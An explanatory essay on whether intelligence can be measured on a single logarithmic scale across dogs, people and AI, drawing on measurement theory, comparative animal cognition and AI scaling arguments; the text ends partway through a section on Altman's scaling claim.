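# Is intelligence a logarithmic scale, and can modest minds combine into a far smarter one?

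## What does it mean to put a dog, a person and a machine on one scale?

For people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI), intelligence is the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of situation. They often compare animals, people and machines on a single scale of this ability. "Dog-level" or "human-level" AI means a system whose general problem-solving matches that of a typical dog or a typical human adult. Above both they place superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines this as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Some forecasters add that the scale is logarithmic, meaning that each equal step up requires multiplying some underlying resource, such as computing power, by the same factor. This claim often appears alongside another, that many modest minds, suitably organised,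 could form a mind far smarter than any of them.

A short version of the first idea appears in a reader's comment on an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on making AI systems do what people intend. The issue was about Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code-writing model. The reader suspected that the steps from dog to human and from human to "unequivocally superhuman" were both small and about the same size, with the three at perhaps 19, 20 and 21 on some absolute scale. The AI of the day might stand at 10 to 15, up from 2 or 3 in the 1980s, though AI has improved so much since that this placement is out of date. The reader admitted that the units were arbitrary and the scale fictional, but used it to explain how AI could improve quickly without seeming to improve at all. Many tasks need several abilities at once, and a system that falls short in any one of them scores close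 to zero. If a job needs ten abilities that can each fail independently, a system that manages each of them 70% of the time finishes the job about 3% of the time, while one that manages each 95% of the time finishes it about 60% of the time.

Another reader replied that the 19-to-21 scale looked like the logarithm of a model's parameter count. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and researchers commonly plot a model's performance against the logarithm of how many it has. If so, a steady climb up the scale requires exponentially growing inputs. The first reader thought this very likely but said the original point was about outputs. The exchange therefore involves two curves. One relates resources to position on the scale, and the other relates that position to success at actual tasks. The curves can bend in opposite directions. Someone who calls intelligence "logarithmic"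 may mean either one, but forecasting how added resources will affect task success requires both.

The claim that minds can combine into a smarter one is also separate from the claim that intelligence is a logarithmic scale. Even if one step means ten times the parameters, and a dog stands one step below a person, the graphs don't imply that ten dogs together could match a person. The graphs describe single networks, in which training adjusts all the parameters together, whereas ten dogs are ten complete small minds that communicate by barking and posture. The logarithmic scale could be exactly right while ten dogs together stayed at 19. A team could also far outdo its members at some task even if no general scale of intelligence existed.

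### Ranks, intervals and ratios

People have long disputed whether things like intelligence can be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured, and its members argued for years without agreeing. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, held that they had really been disagreeing about the meaning of the word "measurement". There are several kinds of measurement, and the kind determines what one may do with the numbers.

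An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. An interval scale has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

Temperature shows the difference between intervals and ratios. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale does not mark an absence of temperature. In Fahrenheit, the same two objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6 instead of 2. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, they are at roughly 333 and 303, so the hotter one's temperature is only about 10% higher. Intervals that are equal in Celsius are still equal in Fahrenheit, so the gap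 from 30 to 60 °C matches the gap from 60 to 90 °C on either scale.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, like the hardness of minerals. According to Stevens, psychologists try to make their tests approximate interval scales, which don't require them to define zero intelligence. Strictly, nobody should average ordinal scores. Stevens accepted this practice because it often leads to fruitful results, but warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal. Accepting it does little harm when a school compares its pupils, but is much more dangerous when the scale runs from a dog to a machine, because nobody can independently check that the steps are equal.

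On an ordinal scale, we can replace the numbers with any others that keep the same order. Here are the forum reader's three positions under two such replacements, where *x* is the original number.

| Scale | Dog | Person | Clearly superhuman | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (the original) | 19 | 20 | 21 | neither |
| 10^(*x* − 19) | 1 | 10 | 100 | person to superhuman |
| 100 × (1 − 10^(19 − *x*)) | 0 | 90 | 99 | dog to person |

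All three rows rank the dog, the person and the machine in the same order. But a person is about 5% smarter than a dog in the top row and ten times smarter in the middle row, while in the bottom row the ratio is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. So "ten times smarter" has no meaning until somebody fixes a unit and a zero for a reason other than how the chart looks. The choice of unit and zero is just as open on the well-known line where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky placed mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein, which *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses.

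Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, challenge even the ranking. They criticize what they call the linear model, the assumption that all intelligent beings fall at least roughly into one order from less to more intelligent. ("Linear" here means one-dimensional, so it covers a logarithmic scale and also a curve of exponential growth, which plots intelligence on a single axis.) They treat general intelligence as the capacity to achieve many goals in many environments. To reduce that to one number, one must list the types of task, weight them and add up the results, and they see no non-arbitrary way to choose the list or the weights. If one choice gives a system a score of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different score.

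Whether a dog or a language model ranks higher on a single scale can depend on how much weight each ability gets. In an invented example, the dog scores 9 out of 10 for following a scent and 1 for algebra, while the model scores 0 and 10. The dog wins by 7.4 to 2 if scent gets 80% of the weight, but loses by 2.6 to 8 if algebra gets 80%.

This is a strong argument against a precise number but a weaker one against a rough order, since an agent that does better at nearly everything on anyone's list would rank higher under nearly any weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that different abilities correlate weakly. If creatures and machines that are good at one thing tended to be good at the rest, one number would work fairly well. But they think the evidence from animals points the other way, since many species are excellent at what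 their way of life demands and poor at much else. They expect AI to be even more uneven.

### Logarithms and log-odds

Stevens wrote that one may properly take logarithms only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Intelligence has no agreed zero, so by his rules it has no logarithm. People can instead take the logarithm of something that does have a true zero, such as a count of neurons or parameters, and then ask whether ability follows it.

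The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power to which ten is raised to get that number. On this scale, a model with 1 billion parameters is at 9, one with 10 billion is at 10, and one with 100 billion is at 11. The steps are equal, but the first adds 9 billion parameters and the second adds 90 billion. In base two, each step is a doubling, so a tenfold increase (an "order of magnitude") covers about 3.3 steps. The forum reader never specified a base, so the single step between dog and person could mean a doubling of resources or a millionfold increase.

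Log-odds apply the same treatment to success. They are the base-10 logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. An agent that succeeds half the time has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. At 90% the odds are 9 and the log-odds about 0.95, and at 99% the odds are 99 and the log-odds about 2. The improvement from 50% to 90% is therefore nearly the same size in log-odds as the one from 90% to 99%, although it is more than four times as large in percentage points.

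Log-odds are more practical than percentages for measuring reliability when a task has many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete about ten steps before its risk of at least one error reaches 10%. At 99.9%, it can complete about a hundred. That gain of 0.9 percentage points is hardly visible on an ordinary chart, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. However, log-odds describe an agent's performance on a particular task. A dog's log-odds on a scent trail have little to do with its log-odds on an algebra test, and the formula doesn't specify how to combine them.

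An early attempt at a logarithmic scale for every possible mind shows what can go wrong. Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, an article on alien minds for the magazine *Analog*, proposed a "Sentience Quotient", or SQ. It is the base-ten logarithm of the result when a brain's information-processing rate, in bits per second, is divided by its mass in kilograms. A human neuron processes about 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second and weighs about 10^−10 kilograms, which gives people an SQ of about +13. Freitas set the bottom of the scale at −70, the score of an imaginary neuron with the mass of the universe that needs the age of the universe to process one bit. The top, +50, is a limit that the physicist Hans Bremermann derived from quantum mechanics. The Cray-1 supercomputer scored about +9 and the Venus flytrap +1.

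Freitas's sentience quotient (SQ) is the logarithm of bits per second per kilogram. This is a proper ratio quantity, so the logarithm is legitimate, but it is the wrong quantity for comparing intelligence. Dividing by mass removes the effect of brain size, so animals from insects to mammals land within a few points of one another. Honeybees and humans nearly tie, so the scale will hardly separate a dog from its owner. One superconducting switch, at 10^11 bits per second and 10^−12 kilograms, scores +23, ten orders of magnitude above a person, although it can solve next to nothing on its own. The SQ also can't measure any gain from combining minds, because a thousand people process a thousand times as much information as one and weigh a thousand times as much, so their score is the same +13. Freitas knew that the quotient measured potential, and conceded that a small or badly programmed brain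 with a high SQ "could still be very stupid".

### Faster, more numerous or better

If modest minds combine into something greater, it could be greater in more than one way. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, which are also described in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and one can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

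The guide's example is finding a fact on the internet. Someone who works at ten times the normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would, unless they think of a clever way to divide the work. In Stevens's terms, speed is on a ratio scale because time has a true zero, so "ten times faster" is literally true. Head count is also on a ratio scale, but it measures the group's input rather than its output. Quality can at best be ranked, and there is no obvious way to multiply it by ten.

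Collectives also have to split work into parts that members can do in parallel, and their members must spend effort on communicating. For these reasons *Superintelligence 5* suggests that one sufficiently fast mind could do anything a comparable collective can. Groups do bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but the guide says this probably matters little, since a fast mind could try different approaches in turn. Large organisations are also slow. A shop can respond to a thief at once only because the company worked out its procedures months or years before. *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo's encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows Bostrom in requiring a quality superintelligence to be at least as fast as a typical human mind. A research community that took decades to reach each insight would therefore not qualify, even if its insights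 were beyond any individual.

For Bostrom, a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform any present-day collective, not just any single person, across many very general domains. Companies and scientific fields already exceed what any one of their members could do, so a group that beats individuals is not necessarily superintelligent. The harder question is whether a group can do something that none of its members can do at all. A thousand dogs can search a forest faster and cover more of it than one dog, but each dog could already search. For them to do algebra, the organisation would have to supply an ability that no dog has.

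## How do dogs, apes and humans compare, and do they form a scale?

Researchers have compared the intelligence of species by measuring their brains and by giving them the same puzzles. Measuring brains is far easier, because it can be done after an animal has died, while puzzles need a live animal that cooperates. For a long time biologists therefore used brain size as a proxy for intelligence, and argued about which measure of brain size to use.

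### Brain mass, brain ratios and neuron counts

Brain mass alone ranks elephants and whales above people. Dividing it by body mass puts marmosets, small monkeys not known for high intelligence, above people. Their brains make up about 2.7% of their body mass, against 2% in humans, according to BuzzFeed News' *Does (Brain) Size Matter?* (2015). By the 1970s Harry Jerison, of the University of California, Los Angeles, had devised a compromise, the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected in a mammal of its size. In a common version, the expected brain mass is 0.12 × (body mass)^0.67, with both masses in grams.

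This formula predicts a brain of about 90 grams for a dog weighing 19.7 kilograms. In *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) measured two dogs of about that size, whose brains averaged 86 grams, for an EQ of 0.96. Their cat had an EQ of 1.04. By this measure, both cats and dogs have about the brain size expected for mammals of their weight.

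The same team also counted neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain. They dissolved brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remained intact, then counted the nuclei in small samples of the liquid under a microscope. They used a stain to find what share belonged to neurons, and multiplied to estimate the total. People who study intelligence are most interested in the count for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which is heavily involved in learning and planning.

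| Animal | Brain mass | EQ | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 35 g | 1.04 | 0.25 billion |
| Dog | 86 g | 0.96 | 0.53 billion |
| Brown bear | 315 g | 0.51 | 0.25 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | about 2.5 | about 6 billion |
| Human | about 1,350 g | about 7 | about 15 billion |
| Pilot whale | about 3,000 g | about 2 | about 37 billion |

The masses and neuron counts for the three carnivores come from Jardim-Messeder and colleagues. The neuron counts for people and pilot whales come from Scott Alexander's blog post *Neurons And Intelligence*, which reviews the subject. The remaining masses and the chimpanzee neuron count are rounded textbook values, and the EQs are calculated from the formula.

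Ranking cats, dogs, chimpanzees and humans by their number of cortical neurons gives the order most people would expect, with wide gaps between them. Neuron counts also help explain why crows and parrots are so capable. Alexander reports that birds have up to 200,000 neurons per milligram of brain, compared with about 25,000 in humans and about 7,000 in elephants. A crow can therefore have as many neurons as a fairly large monkey. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, asked people to rate descriptions of animal behaviour without telling them which animal was involved. The raters judged birds about as intelligent as primates with similar numbers of neurons, but the survey measured human opinion and did not test the animals themselves.

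The bear and the pilot whale don't fit the pattern well. The bear's brain is nine times as heavy as the cat's but has the same number of cortical neurons. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues suspect that a large carnivore, which burns a lot of energy in hunting and often fails, cannot feed both a huge body and a neuron-rich cortex. The count comes from one bear and no behavioural test accompanied it, so it is weak evidence that bears are no cleverer than cats. The pilot whale has more than twice as many cortical neurons as a person. But Dicke and Roth argue, in a review Alexander quotes, that whales and dolphins should process less information than their neuron count suggests because they have a thin cortex, loosely packed neurons and slow connections.

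This may well be right. But if researchers adjust a measure whenever it ranks some animal above people, its agreement with our intuitions is no longer evidence for it. EQ had the same appeal, because it ranks humans first by a wide margin. A fair test has to compare the brain measurements with animals' behavior.

### Which measure predicts behaviour?

In 2006 Deaner and colleagues pooled published experiments on 24 groups of primates. The experiments covered nine kinds of problem, such as reaching food by a detour, using a tool, and learning to switch to the other object after the experimenter moved the reward there. They estimated a single score of general ability for each group. According to *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), this score correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings, and the great apes outperformed all the other groups.

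The next year, Deaner and colleagues checked how well eight measures of brain size predicted the score. Total brain size and total neocortex size (the neocortex is most of the mammalian cortex) did best, and EQ did worse. The result surprised them, according to an announcement from Grand Valley State University.

*A farewell to EQ* (2021) suggests that EQ underrates large animals because it overestimates how much extra brain a larger body needs. In some primate species the males are much larger than the females but no cleverer, so the difference in brain mass between the sexes shows how much extra brain the larger body needs. In these species brain mass rises with only about the 0.27th power of body mass. At that rate, an animal ten times as heavy needs a brain about 1.9 times as heavy to be equally clever. With Jerison's exponent of 0.67, it would need one 4.7 times as heavy.

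*The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) covered a much wider range of animals, giving the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. In the "A-not-B" task, an animal found food in container A three times. It then watched the experimenter put food in A again and move it to B, and passed if it searched in B. In the cylinder task, the animal learned to take food from the open side of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to the opening instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food.

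Species that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.53. Absolute brain volume accounted for 43% to 60% of the variation between species on the cylinder task and on the two tasks combined. EQ accounted for 33% of the variation in the combined score, and brain volume left over after allowing for body mass accounted for only 3%. Brain volume predicted scores on the A-not-B task less well, because the Asian elephant, which had the biggest brain in the sample, got the lowest score. Among primates, the number of kinds of food a species eats was also a strong predictor, but the size of its social groups was not. Diet and brain volume together accounted for about 80% of the differences among primate species, and diet had the larger independent effect in that analysis. Two primate species with equal brain volumes could therefore score quite differently if one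 eats more kinds of food.

How much this tells us about intelligence depends on what the tasks measure. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of the database but denies that it gives insight into the evolution of self-control. Psychologists often reserve that term for giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, distinguish this from the simpler skill of holding back a reach toward visible food. They gave the cylinder task to these three members of the crow family, which performed as well as great apes despite having far smaller brains. Chappell (2016) explains in *Bird brains* that brain size predicted performance when the birds were compared with one another, but not when they were compared with primates. So a rule that works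 within one branch of the animal kingdom can be badly wrong across branches, as in a comparison of dogs with people.

A more recent reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates*, is more critical. The A-not-B task used three cups, so an animal choosing at random would succeed a third of the time. Only monkeys and apes reliably did better. The other animals may have kept going back to the first cup. If so, nearly half of the species that took this task had no measurable ability to rank. However, only three bird species took it, too few to say much about birds. According to the reanalysis, performance correlates with brain size only in monkeys and apes. That is true of the A-not-B results, but MacLean and colleagues found the correlation in other animals as well in the cylinder task.

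### Is a dog like a two-year-old?

In 2009 the psychologist Stanley Coren helped popularise the claim that a dog has the mind of a two-year-old. He adapted tests of early language for dogs and estimated that an average dog can learn about 165 words and signals, roughly as many as a child of two to two and a half understands. The match is therefore mainly in vocabulary. Coren put dogs at least level with three-year-olds in simple arithmetic, so even the original comparison gave dogs more than one mental age.

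A large experiment on apes and toddlers shows why a single age is hard to assign. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks concerned space, quantities and causes, and the social ones concerned communication, learning from others and understanding what others see or intend. These are the percentages of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks:

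| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Following food that goes out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Following food when containers swap places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Pointing to a cup to get its contents | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |

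The children and the chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, though each group beat the other at particular ones. On the social tasks the children scored twice as high as the apes. The averages need care because on many tasks an animal could be right half or a third of the time by guessing. About two thirds of the children's social advantage over chimpanzees comes from learning by demonstration, which was tested in only three trials. The experimenters were human, which might favour children, though Herrmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the partner's species made no significant difference.

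They add that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. A two-year-old child matches a chimpanzee on physical tasks and beats it on social ones. A dog should therefore do worse than the child on physical tasks but come closer at reading people, which is unsurprising because people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with them. Whether the dog or the chimpanzee is smarter depends on how much weight one gives each kind of task. No single test can show that the child is still developing while the adult dog is not.

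### A general factor in dogs, mice and monkeys

A single scale works best if different abilities go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test do tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency in a statistical factor called *g*. It typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's test scores.

Arden and Adams (2016), in *A general intelligence factor in dogs*, looked for such a factor in 68 border collies, all farm dogs from Wales with similar backgrounds. The dogs had to get around barriers to reach a treat, go to whichever of two beakers a person pointed at, and choose the larger of two helpings of food. According to Scientific American's *Dog Intelligence and What It Can Tell Us about Our Own Intelligence*, the quickest dog got past the hardest barrier, a maze with a tube at the end, in 3 seconds, while the slowest took nearly 2 minutes.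 Dogs that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Burkart and colleagues report that the general factor accounts for 17% of the variation, well below the human figure. They also point out that this share shrinks when the subjects are alike, as these dogs were. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, a 2024 study, also found a common factor in dogs, but treats it as a statistical construct until further evidence connects it with general intelligence.

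The evidence is better in mice. In many experiments *g* accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation, and mice that score high on it also do better at tests of reasoning. To check whether *g* was measuring nervousness or fitness instead, one team took 21 other measurements from 43 mice, such as running speed, balance and reactions to stress. They found that fear, senses and movement did not explain the result.

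None of this places a dog and a person on the same scale. People with long legs tend to have long arms, but that doesn't let us rank a person against a kangaroo. A scale across species requires some species to do consistently better than others at most things. Burkart and colleagues call a factor that captures such differences capital *G*. Deaner's score for primates is one example. Another comes from field reports on 62 primate species, which recorded how often the animals invented new behaviour, learned from others, used tools, extracted hidden food and deceived each other. A single factor explained 65% of the variation in these reports, and it correlated with both Deaner's laboratory score and brain size.

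Two studies that tested individuals from several species side by side found no general factor. One covered 99 animals from seven primate species on 17 tasks, and the other covered 23 great apes. Burkart and colleagues reply that individual scores are noisy, that the species were too similar to separate easily, and that a species' particular dispositions can hide a general difference. Chimpanzees and orangutans, for example, are keener than gorillas to pull things apart for food. These explanations are reasonable, but only larger experiments can show whether they are correct.

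A factor can also appear even if there is no general ability. Suppose each species has a set of separate, specialized skills, and species with more skills happen to have all the skills of those with fewer. The species would then rank neatly from bottom to top. Burkart and colleagues doubt this explanation because it doesn't predict the correlation with brain size. The cross-species evidence they reviewed gives some support to a rough scale from lemurs to apes, but it covers only primates and, separately, birds, so it doesn't place dogs on that scale.

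### Macphail's flat line and the broken ladder

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in amount. If one species solves a problem and another fails, the second may simply have poorer eyesight, less appetite for the reward or the wrong limbs for the job. Macphail called these influences "contextual variables", according to *Arthropod Intelligence?*, an article about jumping spiders. They might explain the elephant's poor score in the A-not-B task, which requires animals to watch where food goes, since elephants have poor eyesight but an excellent sense of smell. On this view, "dog-level" intelligence would mean the same as "goldfish-level" intelligence, and the only step on the scale would be between other vertebrates and humans.

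Most of Macphail's colleagues reacted badly to his hypothesis. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, recall that two of them called it "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". Since then researchers have found differences between species that are harder to attribute to eyesight or appetite. For example, monkeys, unlike pigeons, learn a category faster when it depends on a single visible feature and they can ignore everything else. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from work on birds that intelligence varies between species and that some animal behaviour goes beyond learned associations.

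Zentall, who has spent years testing pigeons, is more sympathetic to Macphail's hypothesis. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* argues that many apparent differences shrink once experimenters adapt the task to the animal. The hypothesis may also be impossible to disprove, because nobody can be certain of having removed every unfair disadvantage. But if no result could disprove it, the fact that nobody has done so is weaker evidence in its favor. It would also be surprising if unfair tests alone produced differences that track brain volume so closely. They could explain part of the pattern, since animals with large brains are often primates, with hands and eyes like those of the people who design the tests. That explanation works less well among primates themselves, where the relation with brain size is strongest.

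Hodos and Campbell made a different objection in 1969. Their paper, *Scala Naturae*, takes its title from the old name for the "ladder of nature", on which philosophers ranked living things from lowest to highest, with humans near the top. They complained that psychologists were still using this ladder. A typical study would compare a fish, a rat, a cat and a monkey and present the results as the evolution of intelligence. But none of these animals is descended from another. The cat's line and the monkey's line split long ago and both have been evolving ever since, so a trend across the four animals may not match any change that actually took place.

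The criticism is correct, and later researchers took it seriously. MacLean and colleagues, for instance, used statistical methods that account for how closely species are related, so that a dozen similar monkey species don't count as a dozen independent pieces of evidence. They also estimated the scores of extinct ancestors, and found that apes and capuchin monkeys had evolved high scores independently. The criticism rules out the idea that our ancestors passed through a dog stage, but we can still rank living species on a stated test, just as we can rank animals by running speed without supposing that horses descend from dogs.

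### How many neurons make a step?

Suppose that dogs, chimpanzees and humans lie on one scale, and that the resource behind it is the number of cortical neurons. That number roughly doubles from cat to dog, then multiplies by about 11 from dog to chimpanzee and by about 2.5 from chimpanzee to human.

If ability rose by an equal step each time the number of neurons was multiplied by the same factor, the gap between dog and chimpanzee would be more than two and a half times as large as the gap between chimpanzee and human, which would be only slightly larger than the gap between cat and dog. If ability rose in direct proportion to the number of neurons, the gap between chimpanzee and human would be the largest, at 9 billion neurons, compared with about 5.5 billion between dog and chimpanzee and 0.3 billion between cat and dog. People will probably prefer the first scale if they are thinking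 about finding hidden food and the second if they are thinking about telescopes.

The experiments can't settle which is right. Their results are percentages of correct answers, which can't rise above 100, so improvement has to flatten out near the top whatever happens in the brain. The rankings that support a general factor give even less information about the size of the steps. *Neurons And Intelligence* guesses that ability grows roughly in proportion to processing power, which would make the scale linear. Nobody can test that guess against a logarithmic scale, because there is no measure of ability with equal units from cats to people.

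On the forum reader's scale, which puts a dog at 19 and a person at 20, one step corresponds to about a 28-fold increase in cortical neurons. If the scale is logarithmic, the next step requires the same increase again, so a "clearly superhuman" brain at 21 would need around 430 billion of them. But this calculation assumes that neurons alone explain the difference between dogs and people, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

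### What language and culture add

Even Macphail made an exception for humans, which he attributed to language. Dicke and Roth also think language with grammar amplified an intelligence that was already high. Herrmann and colleagues emphasize culture more broadly. They propose that young children have special skills for learning from other people, and that these skills give them access to everything their group has worked out so far, including words, tools and numbers. They think a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of the abilities we consider distinctively human.

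Their results fit this proposal well. At two and a half, before starting school, children led by a wide margin on the half of the test that matters for learning from others, but on average they were no better than chimpanzees at physical problems. A human brain is about three times as large as a great ape's, so if the extra brain improved every kind of thinking, the children should have led on both halves. However, children that age are still developing, and a general advantage might emerge later. The children also beat the apes on three of the four tasks about causes, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that the distinctive human ability may be a broader grasp of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

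Culture alone can't be the explanation either. The apes in the experiment had grown up in close contact with their human caretakers, yet they hardly ever copied a demonstrated solution. An animal also needs a brain that can take in what others know. The two causes then reinforce each other, because a richer culture gives an animal more to learn and a better learner picks up more of it. Burkart and colleagues see a modest version of this in other species. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while chimpanzees with the same genes from other communities do not.

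This makes the human position on any scale of neurons hard to interpret. People who lived 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but could not do algebra. The enormous difference between them and a modern mathematician required no extra neurons per head. When we compare an adult dog with an adult human, we are therefore comparing a dog's brain with a human's brain plus thousands of years of other people's discoveries. Chimpanzees do pass on some habits, but if they copy new solutions as rarely as they did in the experiment, most of what a clever chimpanzee works out will be lost when it dies.

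## Is the ability of an AI system the logarithm of the resources behind it?

AI developers know how much computation and text they used to train a model, whereas nobody can say how much of a person's ability comes from neurons and how much from upbringing. Forecasters often summarise the resources used to train a model as effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. A new algorithm that gets the same result from half the calculations doubles the effective compute.

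In 2026 a writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued that intelligence behaves like the logarithm of effective compute, and estimated that each tenfold increase adds about 50 IQ points.

### From S-curves to IQ points

The argument starts from how AI models improve on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Models usually score close to zero on a new benchmark. Over the next year or two their scores rise slowly, then steeply, and then flatten out near 100%, so a graph of score against date looks like a stretched S. The writer estimates that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year for the past five years, so each year on the graph can be relabelled as a tenfold increase in compute. On that axis the S-curves are roughly symmetrical, and most benchmarks go from 10% to 90% over 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute, or about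 one on average.

For a benchmark that takes exactly one tenfold step, the curve has a simple formula:

odds of success = (*C* / *C*₅₀)^1.91

Here *C* is the model's effective compute and *C*₅₀ is the amount at which it succeeds half the time. Multiplying *C* by ten multiplies the odds of success by 81, enough to take them from 1/9 (a 10% chance) to 9 (a 90% chance). If *C*₅₀ is 100 units, the model reaches 10% at 32 units and 90% at 316. On an ordinary axis the curve is lopsided, because going from 10% to 50% takes 68 units and going from 50% to 90% takes 216. A benchmark that needed ten times the compute would have a curve ten times as wide. On a logarithmic axis both curves are symmetrical and have the same width, and the writer concludes that this is the natural axis for intelligence.

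Psychologists use curves of the same shape for people. Item response theory places test-takers and questions on one scale, and a person's chance of answering a question correctly rises along an S-curve as their ability increases. The writer estimates that for a typical question, this chance rises from 10% to 90% over 25 to 70 IQ points or more, with an average of about 50. If ten times the compute produces the same rise in a model's score on a benchmark, then a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points. The writer considers anything from 25 to 100 points plausible.

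Suppose a developer wants to raise a model from the equivalent of IQ 100 to 130. If each tenfold increase in effective training compute adds 50 points, the developer needs 10^(30/50), or about four times, as much compute. If it adds 100 points, about twice as much is enough, and if it adds only 25, the developer needs about sixteen times as much.

The writer gives a separate rate of about 100 points per tenfold increase in the compute needed to run a model. Developers who want the best result from a training budget usually increase a model's size and its training text together. A model ten times as large then trains on ten times as much text, which takes about a hundred times the compute, but running it takes only about ten times the compute for each word it produces. The 30-point improvement that quadruples the training compute would therefore double the compute needed to run the model.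 The 100-point rate applies to running a larger model, and one reader of the post expected smaller gains from letting the same model think for longer.

The second rate is harder to apply to cheap models, because developers often train them on the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation. The same reader thought such models were much less than 30 to 100 IQ points behind the originals. The writer agreed that distillation probably distorts the calculation, because it teaches a small model more efficiently than ordinary text does and lets the developer focus on the skills customers want.

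### Where the argument is weak

Another reader objected that the S-curves come from the way people make tests. Nobody publishes a benchmark that current models already pass, and designers choose questions hard enough to keep the test useful for a while but not impossible. A score that can't go below 0% or above 100% then has to rise and flatten out. The reader thought the graphs would look much the same however fast AI was improving.

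The writer replied that this doesn't explain why the curves are symmetrical and similar in width on a logarithmic axis but not on an ordinary one. That pattern is a good reason to plot compute logarithmically, but it doesn't show that the axis measures intelligence. Test designers partly control the width of a curve by mixing easy questions with hard ones. Compute also grew tenfold a year, so its logarithm rose steadily with time. Anything else that grew at that rate, such as spending on some product, would produce equally tidy curves on the same kind of axis.

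A second difficulty is that people 50 IQ points apart don't have brains that differ tenfold in size or energy use. The writer acknowledged this and suggested that some brains may use better "algorithms", learn from better experience or start with more useful inborn tendencies. Another suggestion was that most neurons handle vision and movement, so IQ might depend on a small fraction of the brain that varies much more between people.

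These answers make the theory consistent with human brains, but they aren't evidence for it. Effective compute includes the quality of algorithms and data, so two brains of the same size could differ tenfold in effective compute. But nobody has measured effective compute in people, and if we infer it from their IQ scores, we can't use it to show that IQ is its logarithm.

The exchange rate also assumes an AI with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as a person, which nobody knows how to train. TrackingAI, a project that gives IQ tests to AI models, found that scores on its unpublished questions rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that is the same gain per tenfold increase, which is below the bottom of the writer's range.

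The writer treats this figure as a lower bound, because an AI may find some questions on a test far easier than a person with the same total score would, and others far harder. Its total then rises slowly even if it masters each question quickly. The arithmetic is correct, but the writer is explaining away the only direct measurement without supplying a better one. A proper test would compare the curves for individual questions in people and in models of known compute, using questions the models had not seen in training. The writer could not find anyone who had done this.

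In a later discussion, the writer withdrew the comparison with ordinary IQ because the most widely used IQ scales are based on how rare each score is in the population. The writer kept the comparison for scales based on item response theory, but those are logarithmic by construction. Measuring people on a logarithmic scale is therefore a convention, and the 50-point rate is a guess about how two conventional scales correspond.

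### Altman's logarithm and the scaling laws

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar claim without using IQ points in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" that go into training and running it. By resources he meant mainly data and the computing power needed at both stages. He added that scaling laws predict the gains accurately over many orders of magnitude.

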